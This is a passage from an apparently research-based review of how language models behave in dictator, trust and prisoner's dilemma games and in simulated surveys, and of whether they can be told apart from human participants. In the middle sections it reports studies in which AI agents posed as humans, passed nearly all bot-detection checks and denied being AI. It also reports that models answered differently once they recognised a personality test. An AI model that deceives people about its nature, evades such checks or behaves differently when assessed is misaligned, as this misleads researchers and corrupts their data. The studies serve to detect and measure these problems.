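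Tasks that have little to do with generosity should add more evidence. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) had models answer as particular people, based on those people's earlier survey answers. In one task, the best strategy was to pick the likelier outcome every time. All the models did this, but only 30 percent of people did. That gives a likelihood ratio of 3.3 in favor of a model, and there is no obvious reason generous people would be especially good at the task.

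Even these habits vary between models. Zhang and Ma tested for 16 effects that Toubia and colleagues had measured in people, many of them errors of judgment. Gemma-4-31B-it reproduced 5 of the 16, and DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11.

### Counting models without naming them

It is easier to estimate how many models are in a group than to say which players they are. Suppose that all models split the money evenly in the dictator game and that a share p of people do. If m is the share of players who are models, then the share of all players who split evenly is

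s = m + (1 − m) × p

Solving for m gives

m = (s − p) / (1 − p)

If 21 percent of people split evenly and 30 percent of the players in a study do, then m, the share of models, is 0.09 divided by 0.79, or about 11 percent. In a group of 1,000, that means 114 models and 886 people, of whom 186 also split evenly. The researcher can roughly estimate the number of models, but can't tell from this one choice which of the 300 players who split evenly are models, and more of them are people.

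The estimate requires a large group, because chance alone leaves a range of about 8 to 15 percent with 1,000 players and zero to 23 percent with 100.

A bigger problem is that p, the share of people who split evenly, is hard to know. If it is 25 percent for these people rather than 21 percent, the estimated share of models falls from 11 percent to 7, and if it is 30 percent, the estimate falls to zero. *Paying 1 or nothing in dictator games* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,195 people online divided £1. The average gift didn't differ significantly between real and hypothetical money, but gifts were less spread out when the money was hypothetical. So p can change even when the average stays the same, and a researcher who borrows it from an earlier study may overestimate the share of models.

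People may also play differently when they suspect that some other participants are models. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) calls this spillover. Spillover could change p in the studies where researchers most want to count models.

The assumption that all models split evenly is false too. If only a share q of them do, the formula becomes

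m = (s − p) / (q − p)

With q at 50 percent, the same even-split rate of 30 percent would mean that 31 percent of the players are models, not 11 percent. If models split evenly as often as people do, the rate can't be used to estimate how many players are models. If models split evenly less often than people, adding models lowers the rate. A group with many copies of DeepSeek-R1 could have so few even splits that the original formula gives a negative number of models.

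*Evaluating Social Engineering Risks in AI-based Interaction using Biometrics* (2026) reports an experiment in which human proposers always chose a 50–50 split, while the model kept 60 or 90 percent for itself. A rule that treated even splits as a sign of a model would have misclassified every human proposer as a model and the model as a human. The experiment was tiny, however, with percentages that suggest about 11 participants.

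Researchers can also check a group of participants for models without assuming anything about generosity. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) measured how closely each participant's answers matched those of GPT-4.1 and a Gemma 3 model. If many participants had been models, the scores might have formed two separate peaks, but a statistical test showed no sign of more than one. This is some evidence against a large number of models, but a handful might not produce a visible second peak.

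### Models told to be selfish

Anyone who uses a model to earn money in a game has a good reason to tell it to be selfish. In *The machine psychology of cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) tested how well such instructions work on three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. They gave the models roles such as a selfless philanthropist, a cunning strategist or a ruthless equities trader, then had them play a dictator game and a six-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners.

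| Type of role | Share given as dictator | Rounds in which the model cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 44% | 67% |
| Cooperative | 38% | 62% |
| Neutral | 18% | 56% |
| Selfish | 5% | 41% |
| Competitive | 3% | 34% |

With the selfish roles, the models showed no excess generosity in the dictator game. Even with a neutral role, they gave less than the 27 percent that people give on average, perhaps because the rules gave every player the goal of earning money. In the prisoner's dilemma, the selfish roles lowered cooperation to about 40 percent, which is typical of people.

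But a selfish model can be as uniform as a generous one. At least three quarters of the gifts in the dictator game under the selfish roles were zero, compared with 36 percent in Engel's data on people. A tester who knew about the selfish role could treat a zero gift as weak evidence of a model, but one who didn't know would probably take it as evidence of a person.

Instructions to be greedy had a less extreme effect in the ultimatum game. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,700 games between copies of six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. Each player was told to be greedy, fair or selfless. If the responder rejected an offer, the proposer could make another, for up to five rounds.

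According to the corrected version of October 2026, proposers told to be greedy chose a strategy labelled greedy or very greedy for their opening offer in 896 of 899 games. Yet the responder ended up with 36 to 40 percent of the money on average. People offer about 40 percent in the ordinary one-round game, so a model told to be greedy could look like a typical person.

Yadav and colleagues suspect that training models to be cooperative limits how greedily they can play. But they didn't test base models, and bargaining over several rounds could also have moved the proposers' offers towards the middle. Whatever the cause, generosity isn't a reliable way to identify a model if one sentence from its user can change how generous it is.

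### Are models taking part in online studies?

Language models can pose as people in online surveys, but recent evidence suggests that few do. The worry comes mainly from *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025). Westwood built a program that used OpenAI's o4-mini to complete surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of the questions researchers commonly use to catch bots and careless participants.

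In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks its members over time. They also complain that Westwood withheld the code, so nobody else can check the result. One of them works for Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, and another used to advise it.

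Gordon and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often bots answer online surveys. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, they flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 recruitment companies as probably not written by a human, but about 16 percent of 400 responses from a 13th, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were poor, which suggests they came from scripted bots rather than modern chatbots. Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detection tool, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the tool.

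Game experiments may have even fewer models among their participants. *People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026) reports an auction game in which the researchers excluded one of 1,396 Prolific participants for signs of automated responding, though they may have missed others.

The share of players that are models matters more than any likelihood ratio in the games. If 1 percent of players are models that behave like ChatGPT-4, a cooperative move in the prisoner's dilemma raises the probability that the player is a model to only 2 percent. If 16 percent are, the same move raises it to 28 percent.

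When few participants are models, even a very good detector can flag more people than models. Prolific's tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But a tool that wrongly flags 2 percent of people could still make no mistakes among 124. If 10 of 1,000 participants were models, that tool would flag about 20 people and at most 10 models.

The rates could also rise. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task without supervision. All nine completed a survey, and three ran on the researchers' own computer, where the only cost per survey was electricity.

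### Do kind answers and a friendly tone reveal a model?

Westwood's program did show one prosocial pattern that could identify it as a model. It never agreed with two statements on a questionnaire about wanting to cause disorder in society. Westwood thinks this probably came from safeguards against endorsing socially undesirable behaviour. But a small change to the program's instructions removed the pattern, and Westwood notes that a committed pacifist might also reject every such statement.

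Agents can also be identified when they admit to using AI, but this is rare. Rilla and colleagues tested nine agents, all of which they had told to identify as human. Only one regularly admitted to using AI when asked in the survey, and it did so in 40 percent of its runs. Westwood's program, which was instructed to answer as a person, also hid that it was AI.

Agents may be easier to identify from what they write than from what they choose. Rilla and colleagues compared their nine agents with 3,242 people in a survey about AI. The agents' written answers differed far more from people's than their ratings did, including ratings of trust in AI and willingness to take risks with it. This is discouraging for tests based on games, since a gift is a single number, much like a rating. However, Rilla and colleagues compared average answers, so they would not have detected an agent that gave the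 average human rating every time.

None of this work uses gifts or cooperation to screen participants. *Initial Attempts to Detect or Screen Out AI Responses Prove Elusive* comes closest. It lists online games, video tasks and open-ended questions as tasks that ChatGPT's agent performs differently from people, but the difference in the games may not be greater generosity.

A friendly tone is better established as a marker. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models write replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. They trained a program to tell the models' replies from human ones. It was right at least 85 percent of the time with the standard prompts, and 70 to 80 percent after the researchers tried to make the replies more human.

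A reply's toxicity (hostility or insults, for example) was among the most useful clues on all three platforms, because the models were less hostile than people. Affection, optimism and other positive emotions also often distinguished models from people. Base models from the Llama, Mistral and Apertus families were the hardest to detect. This fits the idea that alignment training makes models nicer than people, at least in what they write.

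Still, one friendly reply is weak evidence that a model wrote it. Pagan and colleagues tested their program on equal numbers of human and model replies. If the program is right 85 percent of the time about both kinds, but only 5 percent of the replies in a group come from models, a reply it flags has a 23 percent chance of coming from a model. The flag is then about as informative as an even split in the dictator game would be if all the models played like ChatGPT-4.

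Written answers that sound like a model don't show whether a model made the participant's other choices. Westwood cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34.3 percent of participants said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. Someone who asks a chatbot to polish a written answer may still decide alone how much money to give.

### People mistaken for models

Researchers have already suspected that models were taking part in their studies, based on evidence that turned out to be too weak. Van der Stigchel and colleagues thought bots might have entered one of their Prolific experiments, partly because of patterns in the response times. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, they accept another researcher's demonstration that those patterns couldn't establish that bots had taken part, though they still consider online behavioral studies vulnerable.

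Researchers can also mistake people with poor English for bots. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman reports that apparent bots were often people in other countries who spoke little English and filled in surveys for money. These people were still a problem for the surveys.

A test based on generosity would wrongly flag a different group. Because giving nothing becomes rarer with age, the test would probably mistake older people for models more often than it would students.

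Excluding participants suspected of being models would also distort what a dictator game measures. If a researcher removed everyone on Mei and colleagues' classroom platform who gave exactly half, the average gift would fall from $26 to about $20, even with no models in the group.

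## Do people notice a partner too generous to be human?

People mostly don't notice unless they are told which partners are models. In the most direct test, people played a trust game with bots that returned far more money than human players did and wrote clearly longer messages. Over nine rounds, they expected only slightly more from the bots than from people. Labelling the bots largely corrected these expectations, although it made people avoid the bots at first.

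### Choosing between two strangers

*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 975 people in Britain and the United States. The experiments used a modified trust game in which an investor, called the selector, chooses between two receivers, called candidates. The selector starts with 10 points and sends both candidates the same question. After reading their replies, the selector either invests all 10 points in one candidate or keeps them. The chosen candidate gets 30 points and returns some of them. Both candidates decide how much they would return before learning whom the selector chose, and all three players see both amounts at the end of the round.

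Each group had five selectors and ten candidates. In the mixed groups, five of the candidates were bots running on the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Jiang and colleagues gave each bot an invented personality and explained the rules, but didn't tell it how to play. Players were anonymous and met in new combinations every round, so a selector could learn how candidates generally behaved but couldn't track any one of them from round to round.

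The first experiment also had 15 groups with no bots. Candidates in these groups returned 12.3 points on average, so investing was usually worthwhile. They promised a specific return in about 60 percent of their replies and often broke the promise, especially in later rounds. Selectors learned to discount these promises and expected 12.8 points on average, close to what candidates returned.

### Generous bots that nobody preferred

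In the 15 mixed groups, nobody told the participants that some candidates were bots. The table shows how the human and bot candidates behaved and how selectors treated them.

| Mixed groups, identities hidden | People | Bots |
|---|---|---|
| Average return, out of 30 points | 11.4 | 19.1 |
| Variance of returns within a round | 42.0 | 11.3 |
| Average length of reply, in characters | 48 | 120 |
| Average return that selectors expected | 12.8 | 13.7 |
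| Share of rounds in which selectors chose them | 45% | 41% |

The people returned 38 percent of what they had, almost exactly the average in Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis. The bots returned 64 percent, close to the 20 points a candidate would return by giving back the investment and half of the profit. ChatGPT-4 often used this rule in Mei and colleagues' trust game. The bots also kept their promises, while people tended to return less than they had promised.

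If selectors had always chosen the candidate with the longer reply, they would have picked a bot in 95 percent of the rounds that had at least one. Some of those rounds had two bots, so any choice would have picked one, but the rule would still have been right in roughly 93 percent of the rounds with one bot and one person. In the second half of the game, selectors picked a bot in 63 percent of the rounds with at least one. Someone who always invested and chose between the two candidates at random would have picked one about 64 percent of the time.

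In groups with bots, selectors made the most profitable choice in 57 percent of rounds, compared with 68 percent in groups without bots. They nevertheless earned more, because they often chose a bot by chance and the bots returned so much. They could have earned considerably more still by recognizing the bots.

Selectors showed no preference for longer replies. It's understandable that they missed the longer-message rule, because they learned what a candidate would return only after choosing, and then met other candidates. To use the bots' generosity, they had to connect it with a style of writing and remember the connection in later rounds.

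At the end of the first experiment, 83 percent of participants in mixed groups thought that at least one player was a bot, but so did 55 percent of those in groups with no bots. Suspicion was therefore only about 1.5 times as common in the groups that had bots.

People may become suspicious for reasons other than generosity. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants exchanged text messages for seven days with a person and with a model disguised as one. They trusted the model more, though some briefly doubted that it was human, usually because it seemed to know about so many subjects.

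### Credit for the wrong partner

Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, tested two explanations for why selectors didn't favour the bots. Selectors might have disliked the bots even when they expected a good return, or they might have failed to learn that bots returned more. The results support the second explanation. After accounting for expected returns, they found no sign that selectors avoided bots whose identity was hidden.

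Selectors' expectations of human candidates became less accurate during the game. In the first round, selectors expected the candidates to return 11.8 points, and they returned 12.9. In the last round, selectors expected 13.7 points, and the candidates returned 9.7.

To explain this, Jiang and colleagues used a standard model of learning, in which each surprise moves a person's expectation part of the way towards the new result:

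new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (points returned − points expected)

Their version has one expectation for people and another for bots. A surprise from one kind of candidate can also change what the selector expects from the other.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a selector expects 12 points from everyone and invests in a bot that returns 19, 7 more than expected. If the learning rate is 0.3 for bots and 0.2 for people, the selector now expects 14.1 points from bots and 13.4 from people. The selector then invests in a person who returns only 8 points, 5.4 fewer than expected. The learning rate is now 0.3 for people and 0.2 for bots, so the expectation for people falls to 11.8 and the expectation for bots to 13.0. The bot returned 11 points more than the person, but the selector now expects bots to return only about 1 point more than people.

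When identities were hidden, Jiang and colleagues found that good experiences with bots raised selectors' expectations of people, and bad experiences with people lowered their expectations of bots. The researchers call this misattribution, but selectors may not have been thinking about two kinds of candidate, since a simpler version of the model, with a single expectation for all candidates, predicted their beliefs about as well.

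A selector who treated all candidates alike should eventually have expected about 15 points, the average across people and bots. Selectors' expectations averaged about 13, so they also underestimated the group as a whole. They may have needed more rounds to learn. The model can't show whether this is the reason, partly because selectors in the model learn only from the candidate they chose, while the real selectors also saw what the other candidate would have returned.

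### What labels changed

In the second experiment, Jiang and colleagues told everyone that some candidates could be bots. Half of the groups also saw an icon that identified each candidate as a person or a bot. In the groups that got only the warning, selectors who invested still chose people and bots equally often.

With the icons, selectors avoided the bots at first, choosing people 53 percent of the time and bots 36 percent in the first two rounds. They expected bots to return slightly more (13.7 points) than people (12.1), though the difference could be chance, so low expectations of bots don't explain the avoidance.

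Other evidence also suggests that some people expect models to be cooperative. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports on a number-guessing game in which cooperating brings no benefit. Of the participants who chose zero because they thought a model would do the same, 36 percent expected the model to cooperate, though this was only a handful of people.

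The preference for people didn't last. In the second half of the game, selectors chose bots 54 percent of the time and people 39 percent. By the last round, they expected 18.2 points from bots and 13.4 from people. They also learned to believe the bots' promises while continuing to discount people's. On average, selectors with labels fell 2.7 points per round short of what the best available choice would have given them, compared with 3.9 points for selectors without labels.

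Human candidates did little to meet the competition by returning more or writing longer replies. In the labelled groups they returned less as the game went on, which kept their earnings steady even though they were chosen less often. Each candidate had little reason to be more generous, because selectors couldn't recognize individual candidates later, so the benefit would have gone to human candidates in general.

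### What happened in longer games

The third experiment repeated the second with 18 rounds instead of 10. Labels had the same two effects, but this time the human candidates' earnings fell in the second half.

Longer play also changed the results when identities were hidden. In the second half, selectors chose bots 50 percent of the time and people 41 percent. The main change was that they chose people less often and kept their points more often, so the gap may not mean they had learned to identify the bots. Selectors with the least accurate expectations were the most likely to keep their points. Generous bots whose identity is hidden may therefore make people less willing to trust anyone, if they lead people to expect too much from human partners.

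Eighteen rounds is still short compared with months of dealing with the same colleague or online seller. Outside the laboratory, people can usually also follow a partner's record, check reviews or ask others, which would probably make a very generous partner easier to notice.

The results also come mainly from one model, which couldn't learn during the game. Jiang and colleagues gave the same instructions and questions to five other models, but these didn't play with live participants. All five wrote longer replies than people did, and all but a small Mistral model returned more points. Selectors would face a different problem with a newer model that returned as few points as people do or wrote equally short replies.

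### When people know that a model is deciding

The early avoidance of labelled bots is an example of the machine penalty, people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with other people. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) measured this penalty in several games with 2,905 people. An early version of ChatGPT sometimes made a decision for another participant, who still received the money, so anyone who treated ChatGPT less generously left that person with less money.

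| Participants' average choice | When a person decided | When ChatGPT decided |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the other player with money | 74% | 62% |
| Returned after being trusted, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Offered in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |

Participants rated the AI as less trustworthy and less cooperative than people, but ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and made higher offers than people did in the ultimatum game. But it returned little in the trust game. Participants couldn't discover any of this because they didn't learn the results of one game before playing the next. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, selectors did see the results, and they went from avoiding bots to preferring them.

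When participants didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved as they did when they knew it was a person. They also let ChatGPT make 38 percent of their own decisions when the other player would know, and 41 percent when the other player wouldn't.

Dvorak and colleagues also asked 647 other people to say which of two decisions came from ChatGPT. These raters did better than chance only in the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56 percent of the time. If the human decisions they saw were typical, a rater who knew that ChatGPT always cooperated could have been right about 72 percent of the time. When raters also saw written justifications, they did better than chance in every game but one. ChatGPT's explanations were more technical than people's and often mentioned expected payoffs.

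Incentives can reduce the machine penalty. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues ran a repeated public goods game with nearly 2,000 people. Letting players reward each other, or letting them punish each other, increased cooperation with partners they assumed were machines. But players cooperated equally with assumed machines and assumed humans only when they could do both.

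### Can a partner be too kind?

A selector benefits from finding a generous partner, but a player in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma can earn more by taking advantage of one. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested how people treat different kinds of model in that game, with 1,152 students in China. Each student played ten rounds, with a new partner every time, and exchanged messages with the partner before choosing.

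Some students played with people and others with GPT-4 agents, each with one of three personas. Cooperative agents tried to help their partner, and selfish agents tried only to raise their own score. Fair agents gave their own interests slightly more weight than the common good.

The students cooperated with the fair agents about as often as they did with other people. Cooperation was about one standard deviation lower with the selfish agents and about half a standard deviation lower with the cooperative ones, even though the students noticed the cooperative agents' kindness and rated them as more trustworthy, likable and fair than people.

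Students who met cooperative agents were divided over whether other participants would return the kindness or exploit it. Those who met fair agents expected the most cooperation from others. The fair agents sometimes broke a promise to cooperate, while the cooperative agents reliably kept theirs. Wang and colleagues suggest that people respond best to a partner who is willing to cooperate, but not unconditionally. They caution that this evidence is correlational. The agents' messages also differed, so broken promises may not be what made the fair agents successful.

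The main results were the same when students knew only that their partners might be machines or people. So being labelled as machines can't fully explain why students cooperated less with the cooperative agents. The agents' behaviour must have mattered too, and their unconditional kindness is the most likely reason.

People have more to lose by exploiting a partner they will play with again. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played a prisoner's dilemma in which each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another. Those who played with GPT-5.2 knew that it was an AI. They cooperated in 49 percent of rounds when they couldn't talk to it, and in 84 percent when they could chat before the first round. Chatting before every round made almost no further difference.

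With chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, though the evidence for a difference was borderline. The two groups played in different laboratories, and those with the AI had 120 seconds to chat instead of 40, so the comparison is imperfect. There was still no sign of a machine penalty.

GPT-5.2 cooperated differently from Wang and colleagues' cooperative agents. It nearly always began by cooperating and rarely defected first, but it retaliated for longer than people did when its partner defected. An estimated 40 percent of participants cooperated with it unconditionally, compared with 15 percent of those with a human partner. Anwar and Georgalos note that these estimates are uncertain, because a participant whose partner never defects appears to cooperate unconditionally even if they would have retaliated.

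People don't seem to think models ought to be more generous than humans. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, participants rated the same gift in the dictator game as most appropriate whether a person or a model acting on someone's behalf made the decision.

### Effects on the next human partner

Playing with a bot can also change how people treat each other. Harrell and Traeger (2025) told 4,171 people that their partner was either a bot or a human. Those who thought they had a bot cooperated less with it, and then less with a new human partner. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* reports that people cooperated more with a programmed partner that always cooperated than with one that chose at random. These partners followed simple scripts, so a language model that can talk might have a different effect.

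## Do simulated survey respondents give nobler answers than real ones?

Usually they do, but not on every question. When language models answer social surveys in place of people, their answers tend to express more responsibility for the climate, more support for redistribution and a better opinion of others than real respondents' answers do. One exception is that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave less trusting answers than real Europeans when asked whether most people can be trusted.

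### How a simulated survey works

A simulated respondent is a model prompted to answer as a particular person would. The researcher gives the model a profile of that person, often taken from a real survey respondent. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) used the profiles of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries. The paper's sample prompt describes a 47-year-old woman in a Polish town who has 14 years of education and a paid job, and lists how much she cares about 21 values, such as helping others or being rich. The model must then choose one of five answers to a question about how worried she is about climate change.

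The researcher repeats this for every profile and every question, usually in a new session each time, and then compares the distribution of simulated answers with the distribution of real ones. Suchecki and Florès asked 15 questions and collected about 210,000 answers from each of two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, in October 2026.

Some researchers instead build artificial profiles by drawing traits such as age, gender and party separately from national figures. These profiles don't match real people, so researchers can compare only the overall results. Researchers can also ask the model how likely each answer is rather than asking for a single answer, and *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tests both methods.

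### Three kinds of error

The average answer can be wrong. Researchers often express this error as

shift = (average simulated answer − average real answer) / standard deviation of the real answers

The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around their average. If people average 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2, a simulated average of 6 is a shift of 0.5 standard deviations.

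The simulated answers can also be too similar to each other, which is called variance compression. Both errors appear in the answers about interest in politics. In the European data, 33 percent of real respondents said they were "quite interested", compared with 80 percent of Gemini's simulated respondents and 89 percent of GPT-5 mini's. One in five real respondents said they were not at all interested, but only one in a thousand simulated respondents did.

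Finally, the differences between groups can be wrong even when the overall average is right. If a model simulates women as too trusting and men as too distrustful by the same amount, the two errors cancel in the average, but anyone who uses the data to study gender and trust will be misled.

Compression varies widely. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), simulated answers to World Values Survey questions in Singapore had about 24 percent of the real standard deviation. GPT-5 mini's answers in the European simulation had roughly 78 percent and Gemini's 93 percent. On six of the 15 questions, including all three about trusting other people, Gemini's answers varied more than people's.

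A model can predict individuals well and still understate how much their answers vary. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This can happen when a model always picks the more popular answer. If 60 percent of people prefer the first life, a model that always picks it agrees with a randomly chosen person 60 percent of the time, while two randomly chosen people agree only 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). But if you surveyed a thousand copies of that model, all of them would pick the first life.

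### What personality tests first showed

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that others would approve of. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) found this bias by giving models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches of different sizes, with a new session for each batch. The models rated each item from 1 to 5.

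GPT-4's average agreeableness score rose from 3.64 when it was given one item at a time to 4.41 when it was given 20 at a time. Its scores also rose on the other three traits that people regard as desirable, and fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on neuroticism, which people regard as undesirable. The average change across the five traits was 1.20 human standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that change would move an average person above about 88 percent of the population.

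All the other models, including versions of Claude 3, Llama 3 and PaLM 2, moved in the same direction, and larger and more recent models generally moved further. They may have been responding to signs that they were taking a personality test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five of its items more than 90 percent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey changed its answers about as much as showing it five items at once.

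Some of the change could have come from a tendency to agree with any statement. Salecha and colleagues checked this by negating the items, so that agreeing indicated less of a trait. GPT-4's scores then changed about half as much, by 0.54 standard deviations, so this tendency can't explain all of the change.

This experiment compares a model with itself, so it doesn't show that models describe themselves as nicer than people describe themselves. Salecha and colleagues warn that the bias may have affected earlier personality comparisons, including the one by Mei and colleagues. If so, the bias should have made ChatGPT look more agreeable, but both versions still scored below most people in agreeableness.

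Later models can also change their answers a lot when told to make a good impression. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave nine models 50 invented personas and told them either to answer honestly or to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the second instruction moved the answers strongly towards socially desirable traits. The effect was much smaller when the model had to choose between two equally flattering statements, because it could not claim both. Salecha and colleagues, by contrast, measured how far models moved without being told to look good.

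### Which answers shift in social surveys?

The European simulation compares newer models directly with people. The table shows the shift on ten of the 15 questions, in human standard deviations. A positive number means simulated respondents agreed more than real ones.

| Attitude | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| People mostly try to be helpful | +0.51 | +1.02 |
| People mostly try to be fair | +0.17 | +1.06 |
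| Most people can be trusted | −0.56 | +0.49 |
| Immigrants make the country a better place | −0.27 | +0.73 |
| The country should admit people of other ethnic groups | +0.19 | +0.56 |
| The government should reduce income differences | +0.48 | +0.47 |
| I feel personally responsible for reducing climate change | +0.66 | +0.54 |
| I am interested in politics | +0.79 | +0.64 |
| Children should learn obedience | −0.41 | −0.58 |
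| I am satisfied with my life | −0.09 | +0.02 |

GPT-5 mini's simulated respondents thought better of other people than real respondents did on all three trust questions. Gemini's rated people as more helpful and slightly fairer than real respondents did, but less trustworthy. A researcher who measured trust with only one of these questions could conclude that Gemini's respondents are too trusting or not trusting enough, depending on the question.

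Both models got life satisfaction almost exactly right, so they weren't giving cheerful answers to everything. They also received only one question at a time, so the shifts can't depend on presenting questions in a batch, as the change in GPT-4's personality scores did.

Suchecki and Florès think the shifts are compatible with both social desirability bias and the left-leaning opinions that other researchers have found in some aligned models. The profiles may also be a cause. The strongest predictor of whether GPT-5 mini's respondents thought other people were helpful was how much they valued helping others, according to their profiles. Most people probably say they value helping others. A model that infers from this that they also find others helpful would give answers that are too kind on average, even if it didn't favor socially approved answers.

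Simulated survey averages are often wrong, whatever the direction of the error. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six models with people in four countries on 15 World Values Survey questions, and 94 percent of the models' 90 averages differed significantly from the human averages. The average of two randomly chosen people was more accurate than the simulated data in 61 percent of cases.

### Does better wording help?

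Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, tested whether changing the prompt could make the answers less noble. They simulated 5,441 respondents to the 2020 American National Election Study with Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1 mini. For nine of their ten questions, they classed an answer as socially desirable, such as spending more to help people pay for health insurance.

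For each of these questions, they calculated a desirability gap. When the answers have no natural order, the gap is the share of simulated respondents who chose the approved answer minus the share of real respondents who did. When the answers form a scale, it is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the length of the scale. A positive gap means the model gave nobler answers than people did.

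The average gap was 0.22 for Llama 8B, 0.12 for Llama 70B and 0.19 for GPT-4.1 mini. Real respondents also skew their answers towards what others approve of, so the models went further than people who may already have been exaggerating.

As in Europe, approval is hard to separate from politics because the approved answer was always the more left-leaning one. Two questions help because they divide left and right only weakly. On drug addiction, GPT-4.1 mini had a gap of 0.30, which politics can't easily explain. But on gender roles its gap was −0.05, meaning its answers were slightly less noble than people's.

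That was one of five negative gaps among the 27 combinations of model and question. In the other four, Llama 70B favoured gay marriage less than people did, both Llama models gave less approved answers than people did on climate change, and Llama 8B did the same on gun regulation. Chapala and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini questions from the World Values Survey in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. Its answers about government surveillance were less approved than people's in all three countries, but its answers to the other seven questions with an approved answer were always more approved than people's.

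They tried four remedies:

- **Rewording** asked what "this respondent" would think instead of addressing the model as the respondent. It also made the language of four questions more neutral.
- **Reverse-coding** turned the question around, for instance by asking whether climate change is unrelated to severe weather.
- **Priming** told the model that it valued logic, objectivity and evidence.
- **A preamble** asked for sincere answers and promised that nobody would judge them.

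The table shows how each remedy changed the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction. Negative numbers are improvements.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gap with the original prompt | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Change with rewording | −0.07 | +0.04 | −0.05 |
| Change with third-person wording alone | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.04 |
| Change with reverse-coding (six questions) | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.11 |
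| Change with priming | −0.05 | −0.02 | +0.04 |
| Change with a preamble | −0.04 | +0.02 | +0.07 |

Rewording removed about a fifth of the gap for Llama 8B and a quarter for GPT-4.1 mini. It made Llama 70B slightly worse, partly because that model already gave the approved answer too rarely on some questions. With only nine questions, most of these changes could be due to chance. The clearest improvements came from rewording in Llama 8B and from third-person wording alone in Llama 8B and GPT-4.1 mini. Priming and the preamble clearly made GPT-4.1 mini worse.

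Reverse-coding helped in Salecha and colleagues' personality test but not here, possibly because political questions are harder to reverse without changing their meaning. For example, the original question on gender roles asked about a family in which the man works and the woman looks after the home. The reversed version asked about a couple who share the paid work and the housework, but people who approve of one arrangement don't necessarily disapprove of the other.

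Chapala and colleagues offer three explanations for why third-person wording works. The model may be less likely to treat the question as a test of itself. It may be less inclined to agree with the user, because it is no longer stating an opinion of its own. Or it may stop playing a character and start predicting what people like that character usually say. Their experiment can't distinguish between them, since all three predict the same improvement.

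The preamble may have failed for a related reason. Survey researchers promise not to judge people in order to relax them, but the promise also mentions judgement. Chapala and colleagues suggest that this could make a model more likely to give safe answers, though they didn't test the idea. It would fit the earlier finding that GPT-4's answers improved as soon as the prompt mentioned a personality survey.

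Rewording had mixed results in other comparisons. It helped on mostly the same questions when the researchers compared GPT-4.1 mini's answers with the 2024 election survey. But it reduced both the desirability gap and the overall mismatch with people's answers in all three European countries on only two of the eight questions with a socially approved answer.

### Altruism and trust in 74 countries

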